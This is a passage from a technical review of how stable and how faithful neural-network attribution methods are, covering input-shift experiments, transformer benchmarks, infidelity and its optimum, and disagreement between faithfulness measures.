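Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in any direction near $p$, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two points, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires the gradient to have at least some fixed length throughout the neighbourhood.

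The proof first uses the weights to bound the Hessian. A short step $u$ along the surface turns the unit gradient by at most $\|\nabla^2 f\,u\| / \|\nabla f\|$, so a bound on the Hessian and a minimum length for the gradient together limit how sharply the surface can bend. Adding up the turns along the path bounds the total turn. For example, the contour lines of $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ are circles. On a circle of radius $R$, the Hessian doubles every vector and the gradient has length $2R$, so the gradient turns by $1/R$ radians per unit of distance. A walk of length 0.1 around a circle of radius 1 therefore turns it by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

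Unlike the curvature bound for max-sensitivity, this bound divides by the length of the gradient. If two places have the same Hessian, the map is easier to turn where the gradient is shorter. That is worrying for saturated inputs, where the network's output has levelled off and so the gradient is short. The bound also uses distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. Two images that look the same may be far apart along the surface, and the theorem then permits very different explanations.

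The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the evidence that large changes occur comes from the experiments. It also covers only the plain gradient, so for the other five methods Dombrowski and colleagues have experimental results but no matching proof. A smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound, which suggests softer activations as a defence, and they went on to test this.

Bending explains how the map can change, but matching an arbitrary picture also requires many independent directions in which to change the input. A rough count suggests that the size of the input provides them. VGG-16 takes 150,528 input values and returns 1,000 class scores. Holding all the scores fixed removes at most about 1,000 directions, which leaves nearly 150,000 for shaping a map of 50,176 pixels.

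### Shifting the input and the model together

In the often-cited paper *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) instead added the same constant vector to every input and adjusted the model to cancel it. If a first-layer unit computes $w \cdot x + b$ and every input moves by $m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ restores the original value. The weights do not change, and the two networks give the same output for each original input and its shifted version.

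Suppose an analyst using the investment model records the first investment as the amount above 500 rather than the full amount. The formula becomes $C = 525 + 1.05\,z_1 + 10\,x_2$, and an investment of 1,000 now appears as $z_1 = 500$. The predictions and the gradient do not change, but gradient times input now attributes 525 to the first investment instead of 1,050, only because the analyst recorded it differently.

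Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network that was 98.3 per cent accurate, shifting the pixel range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps before and after the shift, but the maps from gradient times input changed. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, whose value moved with the shift, and different ones when the baseline was a vector of zeros. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

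A shift that varies from pixel to pixel can change the explanation more. When the researchers shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern, the pattern appeared in the maps from gradient times input, and integrated gradients now failed with the black baseline too. They also used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift so that gradient times input would give one digit a map they had chosen.

This is weaker evidence of explanation sensitivity than the searches provide, because both the model and the input changed, and the shift was not small. With the zero baseline, we should also expect the two maps to differ, because zero means black on the original scale and white on the shifted one, so each map compares the digit with a different reference image. In practice, a user who accepts zero as a default may not know which image it stands for.

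### Do the early results hold for current models?

The experiments from 2017 to 2019 used convolutional networks. Much of computer vision has since switched to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them. Small changes to the input still move gradient maps in these models, but the ranking of methods by stability has carried over less well.

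In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) computed max-sensitivity for 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with seven models from the transformer family. The table shows four of the eight models. ViT-B/16 is the standard transformer design, in which every patch can attend to every other. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses a form of attention that takes less computation.

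The table includes two methods not yet described. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer and returns a coarse heat map. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and assigns more importance to the parts that were visible when the score was high.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
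| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

These scores can't be converted into angles as the 2019 scores can, because Nishankar and colleagues scaled each map so that its largest entry is 1 instead of scaling it to unit length. Some of the scores therefore exceed 2.

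On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient was about three and a half times as sensitive as on ResNet-50. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each score is an average over images and a few extreme images can dominate it. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, a repeat on 100 images gave ViT-B/16 a median of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, because some images scored far higher than the rest, up to 523. Nishankar and colleagues publish medians for only these two methods. Scores also depend on the implementation. In the same repeat, which used different code and read from a different layer, plain Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on ViT-B/16 instead of 1.94.

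They used a single random seed and drew only three noisy copies of each image, so the true maxima are probably higher still.

The advantage that Ghorbani and colleagues found for integrated gradients mostly disappears. Integrated gradients was less sensitive than the plain gradient on only two of the eight models, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, but less sensitive than gradient times input on six. However, Ghorbani and colleagues measured resistance to a search, and a method could withstand a search well and still do poorly under random noise.

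The benchmark also gives mixed evidence for the claim that methods which query the model are less stable. LIME was among the most sensitive methods, but RISE was among the least, possibly in part because its maps are very diffuse. Attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers and uses no gradients, scored just 0.09 on ViT-B/16. Its maps were almost flat and located objects poorly.

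A worst-case search gave the opposite order for the two architectures. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, looked for the small input change that turned the gradient map furthest, with a penalty for changing the output. With maps scaled to unit length, the average score was 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16. The penalty lowers the score, so the maps turned by at least roughly 35 and 6 degrees, respectively.

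The experiments differ in almost every other respect. Nishankar and colleagues used public pretrained networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on Imagenette, a small ten-class subset of ImageNet, and reached only 77 per cent accuracy with ResNet-50 and 67 per cent with ViT-B/16. They replaced the transformer's usual smooth activation function with ReLU and took gradients of log-probabilities instead of logits. They also found that a larger learning rate could cut the ResNet-50 score from 0.61 to 0.10. Since one training setting can change the score sixfold, we can't tell from either study whether transformers as a class have more fragile gradient maps than convolutional networks.

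Neither study tried to make a transformer's map match a chosen picture, so neither directly repeated the strongest of the early results. *DAVE* (2026) proposes an attribution method for vision transformers and describes stable, high-resolution explanations for these models as an open challenge.

### Medical images, tables and text

Slight noise can shift even a coarse map of a medical image. *CAMEO* (2026) reports a test on 3,000 images of skin conditions. The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each image three times and compared the resulting Grad-CAM maps with the originals. The average similarity was 0.758, where 1 means identical. They had set 0.7 as the limit for a stable explanation, and 24.8 per cent of the images fell below it. A slightly stricter limit would have flagged many more images, because the average was so close to 0.7.

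Some researchers treat a large change in the explanation as a good sign. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) compares explanation maps before and after adversarial changes to retinal scans and chest X-rays. The correlation between the before and after maps fell almost to zero for the paper's own method, lower than for any competing method. The adversarial changes also affected the models' confidence and accuracy, so a map that tracks the model should have changed too. The paper warns that a low correlation shows sensitivity to that particular change and is not by itself evidence of faithfulness.

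For tabular data, how far an explanation appears to move depends heavily on which input changes count as realistic. Random noise can produce a record that no real person would have. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) instead moved each record slightly towards a typical record from a nearby group, and dropped any altered record whose prediction changed. They expect explanations to score as more robust under these changes than under random noise, and they list this among the properties of a good robustness measure. Some of the instability found with random noise may therefore come from inputs that would never occur in practice.

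They tested DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation on eight datasets, and left out the plain gradient and gradient times input because earlier work had found them unstable. On census records used to predict income, integrated gradients was on average the least robust of the three. The order varied between datasets, which is another reason not to assume that integrated gradients is always the stable choice.

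An image can change by a single grey level, but the smallest edit to a text replaces a whole word, which may alter the meaning. Replacing words also makes explanations harder to compare. If "good" was the top word and an edit turns it into "great", a plain overlap measure counts the top word as lost, although the explanation still highlights the same idea. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) finds some standard similarity measures too sensitive to judge robustness and proposes giving partial credit for synonyms.

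Paraphrasing has had modest measured effects so far. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) uses a stability score based on SHAP, where higher means more stable. When BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative, paraphrasing lowered its score from 0.1097 to 0.0945. The score for RoBERTa, a related model, fell from 0.1995 to 0.1792 on the same data. The difference between the two models was much larger than the effect of paraphrasing on either.

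*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests its own attribution method on newer models that generate text. The method is also called RISE but is unrelated to the image method. After a paraphrase, the rank correlation between explanations averaged 0.69, and the five highest-scoring parts of the prompt overlapped by 86 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining variation to real changes in what the model's output depended on, rather than to noise in the method. A paraphrase can change both, so the two figures alone cannot show whether the paper is right.

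## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be measured?

An attribution implies predictions about the model. If it assigns 2 points of the output to one pixel and 1 point to another, removing the first should lower the output by about 2, and removing both should lower it by about 3. Researchers can check these predictions by changing the input and rerunning the model, without asking people whether the attribution looks sensible. The main difficulty is choosing which changes to try.

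### Removing random groups of features

Ancona and colleagues compared two conflicting maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion of single pixels did not. Either map could be right, because an empty middle may well be evidence for a zero. The researchers then set pixels to zero in order of their scores. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking changed it more. The pixels in the middle may matter a lot together even if each matters little alone.

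They therefore defined a property for groups of every size, called "sensitivity-$n$". An attribution satisfies it if the scores of any $n$ features add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. Despite its name, the property has nothing to do with how much an explanation changes. It is the same as completeness when $n$ is the total number of features. Occlusion of single features satisfies it for $n = 1$ by construction. None of the methods they tested satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model is linear, because one number per feature cannot represent how features interact.

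To measure how close a method comes, they drew 100 random groups of features of a given size for each input and correlated the groups' summed scores with the drops in output. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs and repeated this for groups of up to about 80 per cent of the features. Occlusion did best on small groups and got worse as the groups grew, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large ones. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations at nearly every size, which suggests that the network behaved almost linearly.

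A correlation ignores the overall size of the scores. If we double every score, the predicted drops double but the correlation stays the same. Yeh and colleagues also objected that setting features to zero is only one of many changes a user might care about, and that a correlation is hard to optimise.

### Infidelity

Their replacement is infidelity, the expected squared gap between the predicted and actual changes in output:

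$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The vector $I$ is the amount subtracted from the input, so the model runs on $x - I$. The product $I \cdot \Phi(x)$ multiplies each feature's score by the amount subtracted from that feature and sums the results to get the drop in output that the explanation predicts. The actual drop is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. The expectation averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops over the perturbation distribution $\mu$, which determines which changes are tried and how often. A lower value is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact.

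In the investment model, for example, $I = (100, -20)$ takes 100 from the first investment and adds 20 to the second. Because the model is linear, the gradient predicts the effect of every such change exactly, so it has zero infidelity under any perturbation distribution.

The formula requires scores per unit of input. Gradient times input gives the first investment a score of 1,050, which is already in units of output. Multiplying that score by a change of 100 in the investment gives a predicted drop of 105,000, and the explanation looks very inaccurate because of its units. For such scores, Yeh and colleagues describe each perturbation by which features it removes, and compare the drop in output with the sum of those features' scores.

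### The product of two features

The function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ shows which explanations score well on infidelity. Suppose the test sets the first feature, the second feature or both to zero, each with probability 1/3. The output drops from 1 to 0 in every case.

| Explanation | Predicted drop, first removed | Predicted drop, second removed | Predicted drop, both removed | Infidelity |
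|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Completeness split, $(1/2, 1/2)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Optimum, $(2/3, 2/3)$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/9 |

The gradient gives the correct effect of removing each feature alone but counts the effect twice when both are removed. The split that satisfies completeness, which integrated gradients also gives with a baseline of zero, is correct for removing both features but wrong for removing either alone. The optimum is wrong in all three cases, but its errors are smaller. Zero error would require both scores to be 1 and their sum to be 1. No explanation that adds one score per feature can meet these conditions, because the two features interact.

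### The explanation with the lowest infidelity

Finding the optimum is a least-squares problem. Write $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the actual drop and $\phi$ for the vector of scores. Setting the derivative of the expected squared gap to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(I^\top \phi - \Delta(I))\big] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)].$$

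This is ordinary linear regression without an intercept, with the perturbations as the data and the drops in output as the values to fit. For the product, the three perturbations are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the equations, multiplied by 3, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is $(2/3, 2/3)$. Computing it takes only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

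Yeh and colleagues also write the optimum in terms of gradients. The drop $\Delta(I)$ equals the dot product of $I$ and the average gradient on the line from $x - I$ to $x$, the same average that integrated gradients uses. The optimum is therefore a weighted average of these average gradients over many perturbations, with $I I^\top$ as the weight. They describe it loosely as a combination of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

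The matrix has an inverse only if the perturbations vary in every direction. If no perturbation changes a certain pixel, that pixel's score doesn't affect the test result, so any score is equally good. In such cases, Yeh and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal or use a pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest of the equally good solutions.

The least-squares form also splits infidelity into two parts:

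$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \text{INFD}(\phi^*) + (\phi - \phi^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\,(\phi - \phi^*).$$

The optimal explanation's infidelity comes from interactions and curvature in the model, which no additive explanation can capture. Only infidelity above this minimum is due to the choice of explanation. In the example, the gradient's infidelity is 1/3, of which 1/9 is unavoidable and the other 2/9 is avoidable. High infidelity alone does not show whether the explanation is poor or the model is hard to summarise with one score per feature.

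### Known methods as special cases

Several familiar methods are optimal for particular perturbations. The table gives each optimum and its value for the product at $(1, 1)$. Multiplying the optimal scores by the input gives occlusion and the Shapley value.

| Perturbation | Optimal explanation | For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A vanishingly small change to one feature at a time | Gradient | $(1, 1)$ |
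| Removing one feature at a time | Occlusion of single features | $(1, 1)$ |
| Always replacing the whole input with one fixed baseline | Any explanation that satisfies completeness | Any two scores that add up to 1 |
| Removing groups of features, with Shapley weights | Shapley value | $(1/2, 1/2)$ |

Since completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, even $(5, -4)$ has zero infidelity in the third case. Any test that relies on a single perturbation has this weakness.

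For the Shapley value, the weight on each group of $k$ features out of $d$ is proportional to

$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)}.$$

This gives most weight to very small and very large groups. The formula divides by zero for the group of all $d$ features, so the usual fix is to require the scores to add up exactly to the total drop. In the product example, the two single-feature groups get equal weight and the scores must add up to 1, so each feature gets a score of one half.

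Yeh and colleagues also proposed two new perturbations, whose optimal explanations are new methods:

- *Noisy baseline* replaces the whole input with a baseline plus random Gaussian noise. An explanation must then account for the drop to many slightly different baselines, which makes it a more robust version of completeness. Because the noise varies in every direction, it also picks out a single optimum.
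- *Square removal* blacks out a randomly placed square of an image. Removing scattered pixels takes away little information, since the neighbouring pixels largely reveal what was there, and a large image has far too many possible groups of pixels to test. The squares were up to 10 pixels wide on MNIST, up to 15 on CIFAR-10 and between 10 and 30 on ImageNet.

### How ordinary methods scored

Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on the same 50 images per dataset that they used for max-sensitivity, with 1,000 perturbations for each. They used the noisy baseline for scores not multiplied by the input and square removal for the rest.

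| Method | MNIST, not multiplied | MNIST, multiplied | CIFAR-10, multiplied | ImageNet, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimum for the test's own perturbations | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because infidelity is in squared units of the model's output and each dataset had its own network. The explanations in the last row were bound to have the lowest infidelity, since Yeh and colleagues fitted them to the same kind of perturbation that the test used. Their infidelity is still a useful estimate of the part that no additive explanation can avoid. On CIFAR-10, this part was only about 2.3 of the gradient's 16.

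SHAP had by far the lowest infidelity of the existing methods on CIFAR-10. Its lead may partly reflect its similarity to the test, since both remove groups of features.

Before computing these figures, Yeh and colleagues rescaled the explanations to minimize their infidelity. In the product example, this turns both the gradient and the completeness split into $(2/3, 2/3)$, and all three explanations then have an infidelity of 1/9. Infidelity after rescaling therefore tests only the signs and relative sizes of the attribution scores.

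Rescaling also limits how badly an explanation can score. An explanation with no useful information can be multiplied by zero, so it never scores worse than a map of all zeros. The three gradient-based methods have almost identical scores on CIFAR-10, as we would expect if they were all close to that limit.

### Could people tell what the model relied on?

Low infidelity is useful only if it helps someone learn something true about the model. To test this, Yeh and colleagues built classifiers for inputs that had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and they knew which half each classifier relied on. When picture and caption always agreed during training, the model relied on the picture. Its accuracy was 90 per cent from the picture alone and 50 per cent, which is chance, from the caption alone. For a second model, they replaced 60 per cent of the pictures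 with pictures from another class. This model relied on the caption, with 98 per cent accuracy from the caption alone and 50 per cent from the picture alone.

Sixteen people then saw inputs, predictions and explanations, and judged which half the model had used. Each person did one task for every combination of the two models and four explanations, which gave 32 judgements per explanation.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct judgements |
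|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimal explanation | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Only the result for the optimal explanation supports Yeh and colleagues' conclusion that infidelity generally agrees with how well people do. The first three figures correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 32, and guessing would give about 16.

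That explanation also had a large advantage, because Yeh and colleagues defined its perturbations as removing the left or right half of the input, the same two options people had to choose between. The optimal scores in each half must add up to the drop in output when that half is removed, so the map almost contains the answer. A user who already knows the question is "picture or caption?" could skip the map, remove each half in turn and compare the drops. The experiment shows that the gradient-based maps failed to reveal a simple fact about the model, but it gives little evidence that low infidelity under some other perturbation, such as random squares, would help people as much.

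### The choice of perturbation can decide the winner

In the product example, suppose the test removes both features with probability $q$ and otherwise removes one of them at random. The gradient then has infidelity $q$, and the completeness split has infidelity $(1 - q)/4$. The gradient has lower infidelity if $q$ is below 20 per cent and higher infidelity if $q$ is above it, even though the model and the explanations are the same in both cases.

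Small noise favours the gradient much more strongly. If the test adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each feature, the gradient's infidelity is $\sigma^4$ and the split's is $\sigma^2/2 + \sigma^4$. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the split's infidelity is more than 1,000 times the gradient's, but it is half the gradient's when the test removes features with equal chances. Optimal rescaling would give these two explanations the same infidelity, but changing the test could still reverse the order of explanations that rank the features differently.

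Recent papers report both kinds of score as infidelity. *FRInGe* uses 50 Gaussian perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) rescales the maps and then replaces square patches. It acknowledges that any perturbation distribution biases the evaluation, and presents its scores as faithfulness under one protocol. Tests that remove the highest-scoring features have the same problem, because their rankings of methods depend on the baseline (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025).

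*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP, all fit a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. LIME and SHAP, for example, compare outputs on inputs with some features removed, while SmoothGrad compares gradients on noisy inputs.

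Their "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let $d$ be the smallest maximum error that a linear explanation can achieve over the whole input space. Every linear explanation then has an error of at least $d$ at some point. A test in a neighbourhood that contains this point will reveal the error, even if the explanation is accurate elsewhere.

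The theorem alone is not very worrying, because the bad neighbourhood might contain only inputs that nobody cares about. But an experiment by Han and colleagues shows that ordinary choices of how to alter the inputs can also reverse a ranking of explanation methods. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained 100 predictions. They altered the features with the lowest scores, which should barely affect the prediction if the scores are right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern on a dataset of home loans, and when they altered the highest-scoring features.

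They suggest choosing methods by checking whether the explanation of a linear model returns the model's weights. For continuous data, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass, while integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP fail because they return the weights multiplied by the input. But this check assumes that the user wants effects per unit. In the investment model, it would rule out the shares of 1,050 and 500, which are correct if the user wants each input's contribution to the output.

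### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Almost none of them minded that the numbers differed, since they knew the methods use different scales. They worried when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One of them described a refused loan where bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal in one explanation and a reason against it in another.

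Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

If Han and colleagues are right, neither method is better in some of these conflicts, because the two methods describe the model's response to different changes. Users can settle a conflict with infidelity only after they have said which changes matter, and the interviews suggest that they rarely do this.

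### Does infidelity recognise a good explanation?

Two groups of researchers have tested infidelity on explanations whose quality they believed they knew. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, which make predictions through a readable series of yes-or-no questions. They trained trees on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes and built each explanation from the pixels the tree had checked to make its prediction. They regarded these explanations as perfect, so they expected infidelity and three other measures to give perfect scores. None did, and even the best was off by 30 per cent. The researchers concluded that current measures are not reliable enough for real use.

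This conclusion is too strong for infidelity. An explanation can be perfect in the sense of identifying the right pixels and still have nonzero infidelity, because infidelity measures how well it predicts the effect of changing them. For example, a tree that outputs 1 only if two pixels are both bright computes the product $x_1 x_2$ for pixels that are either black or white. The best possible additive explanation of that function still has an infidelity of 1/9 when the removals are equally likely.

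Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoided this problem by testing only whether measures rank explanations in the right order. They damaged explanations of models trained on 13 tabular datasets and checked how often each measure ranked the intact version above the damaged one, where chance is 0.5. Each explanation was a set of curves, each giving a feature's score at each of its values. They either added noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's scores among the feature's values, so that a high income might receive the score that belonged to a low one.

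| Measure | Small noise | Large noise | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |

Faithfulness correlation, which is closely related to the measure by Ancona and colleagues, compared the summed scores of random groups of features with the change in output when those features were replaced with their averages. It almost always ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one. Infidelity, here with Gaussian noise of 0.2 standard deviations, ranked the shuffled explanation higher about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because infidelity mostly tests the sizes of the scores when the perturbations are local, and shuffling keeps those sizes.

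Part of the problem may be that the curves give contributions to the output, whereas infidelity with Gaussian noise needs effects per unit of input. For $f = 10x$, where $x$ averages zero, the correct contribution at $x = -1$ is $-10$, but the slope is $+10$. Unless the scores are converted first, a correct explanation will appear badly wrong. The result is strong evidence against applying this version of infidelity to contribution scores, but weaker evidence against the definition itself. The good results for max-sensitivity also call for caution, because noise and shuffling make curves jagged, and a constant explanation would score better than all of them.

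Selbæk and Hammer propose replacing such measures with a test of whether adding up the curves reproduces the model's predictions. On new data, curves from SHAP reproduced about 80 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions and those from LIME 54 per cent. Their measure detected damaged explanations about as well as faithfulness correlation did, and they do not claim that it is better. It evaluates a method over a whole tabular dataset, so it cannot be used to check whether a particular saliency map is faithful.

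### Choosing the test to fit the use

A better formula may not end the disagreement between measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity and two common removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the features named by an explanation are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features remain.

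Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even in a tiny model. Suppose one explanation of $f = 0.4\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ selects only $x_1$ and another selects only $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 0.6, while removing $x_1$ lowers it by 0.4, so the $x_2$ explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only $x_1$ gives an output of 0.4, while keeping only $x_2$ gives 0, so the $x_1$ explanation scores better on sufficiency.

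Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is mistaken. An explanation can be accurate only if it has a definite meaning, and a list of scores could mean either that the features are necessary for the prediction or that they are sufficient for it. The evaluator has to decide what the scores mean, which inputs to compare and how to combine the results, and should justify these decisions by the explanation's intended use.

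Their main example is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a Shapley calculation that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. This baseline makes more sense than setting every feature to zero, because applicants want to know what separated them from someone who got the loan.

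But an explanation's intended use does not determine every choice. The official guidance on these notices allows an applicant to be compared with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If an applicant's savings are typical of all applicants but well below those of people who narrowly passed, savings could appear among the reasons under the second comparison but not the first.

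## Is an explanation that changes easily therefore unfaithful?

A theorem by Yeh and colleagues shows that instability sometimes proves an explanation is unfaithful, but whether the theorem applies depends on which changes to the input researchers decide matter. They must make the same decision to measure infidelity directly. Max-sensitivity is simpler to measure because it requires only a radius, but using it to prove that an explanation is unfaithful doesn't avoid that decision.

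### Why instability looks like a fault

Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a network that classifies a pathology image as malignant. A clinician might take a biopsy where the attribution scores are high. But the network might also classify a visually indistinguishable image as malignant, with high scores somewhere else. Both predictions may be correct, yet the clinician has no good reason to prefer either site.

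Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two general arguments for stability. First, an explanation that is valid around a point, whether a saliency map or a decision tree, should stay roughly constant near that point. Second, people use explanations to predict what the model will do on similar inputs, and only a stable explanation can stand in for the model over a small neighbourhood.

In the January 2019 version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues concluded that explanations that differ greatly between two such similar inputs are unfaithful. They also found evidence that such pairs exist for an ordinary MNIST network. When they measured relative changes, to make the explanation and the prediction comparable, the gradient's max-sensitivity was 3 to 14 times the prediction's, depending on the radius.

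Some researchers still hold a version of this view. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, but acknowledges that the relationship may depend on how one measures faithfulness.

Unlike the theorem, all these arguments rely on the assumption that a model which gives similar outputs on similar inputs does so for similar reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg listed this among the unproven assumptions behind faithfulness tests.

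### When instability does imply infidelity

The theorem appears in the appendix to the NeurIPS version and concerns the worst infidelity within a radius $r$ of the input:

$$\text{INFD}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|u\| \le r} \text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x + u).$$

As before, $I$ is the amount a perturbation subtracts from the input, and $I \cdot \Phi(x)$ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts. Three quantities describe how much things vary within the radius:

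$$A = \max_{\|u\| \le r} \mathbb{E}_I\,|I \cdot \Phi(x+u) - I \cdot \Phi(x)|,$$
$$B = \max_{\|u\| \le r} |f(x+u) - f(x)|,$$
$$B' = \max_{\|u\| \le r} \mathbb{E}_I\,|f(x+u-I) - f(x-I)|.$$

$A$ is the variation in the predicted drops. $B$ and $B'$ are the variation in the model's output before and after the perturbation. If $A$ is larger than $B + B'$, then

$$\text{INFD}_{\max}(x) \ge \left(\frac{A - B - B'}{2}\right)^2.$$

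To prove it, take the nearby input $x + u$ that changes the predicted drops most. Between $x$ and $x + u$, the predicted drops change by $A$ on average, but the actual drops change by at most $B + B'$. The explanation's errors at the two inputs therefore differ by at least $A - B - B'$ on average, so the average error at one of them is at least half that. Infidelity is the average squared error, which is at least the square of the average error.

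All three quantities are in units of the model's output, so the theorem avoids the problem of comparing logits with logits per pixel.

Yeh and colleagues state the bound without requiring $A > B + B'$, but it fails without that condition. In the investment model, the gradient never changes, so $A = 0$, but the output does change. Squaring the negative difference then gives a positive lower bound, although the gradient's infidelity is zero.

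High max-sensitivity does not guarantee that the condition holds. Yeh and colleagues suggest using max-sensitivity to approximate $A$, but they prove only that $A$ is at most max-sensitivity times the average length of $I$. This means $A$ must be small when an explanation is stable, but it can also be small when the explanation is unstable. Suppose every perturbation removes two neighbouring pixels together, and a score of 1 moves from one pixel to the other. The explanation changes by 1.41, but the drops it predicts stay the same.

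### Stable explanations can be empty, and unstable ones correct

The constant explanation, which is the same for every input, has zero sensitivity and shows that a stable explanation can be unfaithful. Showing that an unstable explanation can be faithful requires a separate argument.

Nearly constant explanations have occurred in practice. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of explanations for models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records. One model, an ensemble of decision trees, was so confident about some records that SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. To be able to scale the scores to sum to 1, the researchers added a tiny constant to each, which made the all-zero explanations uniform. SHAP on this model received the highest robustness score in the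 audit, 0.978 out of 1, although the researchers call such explanations uninformative.

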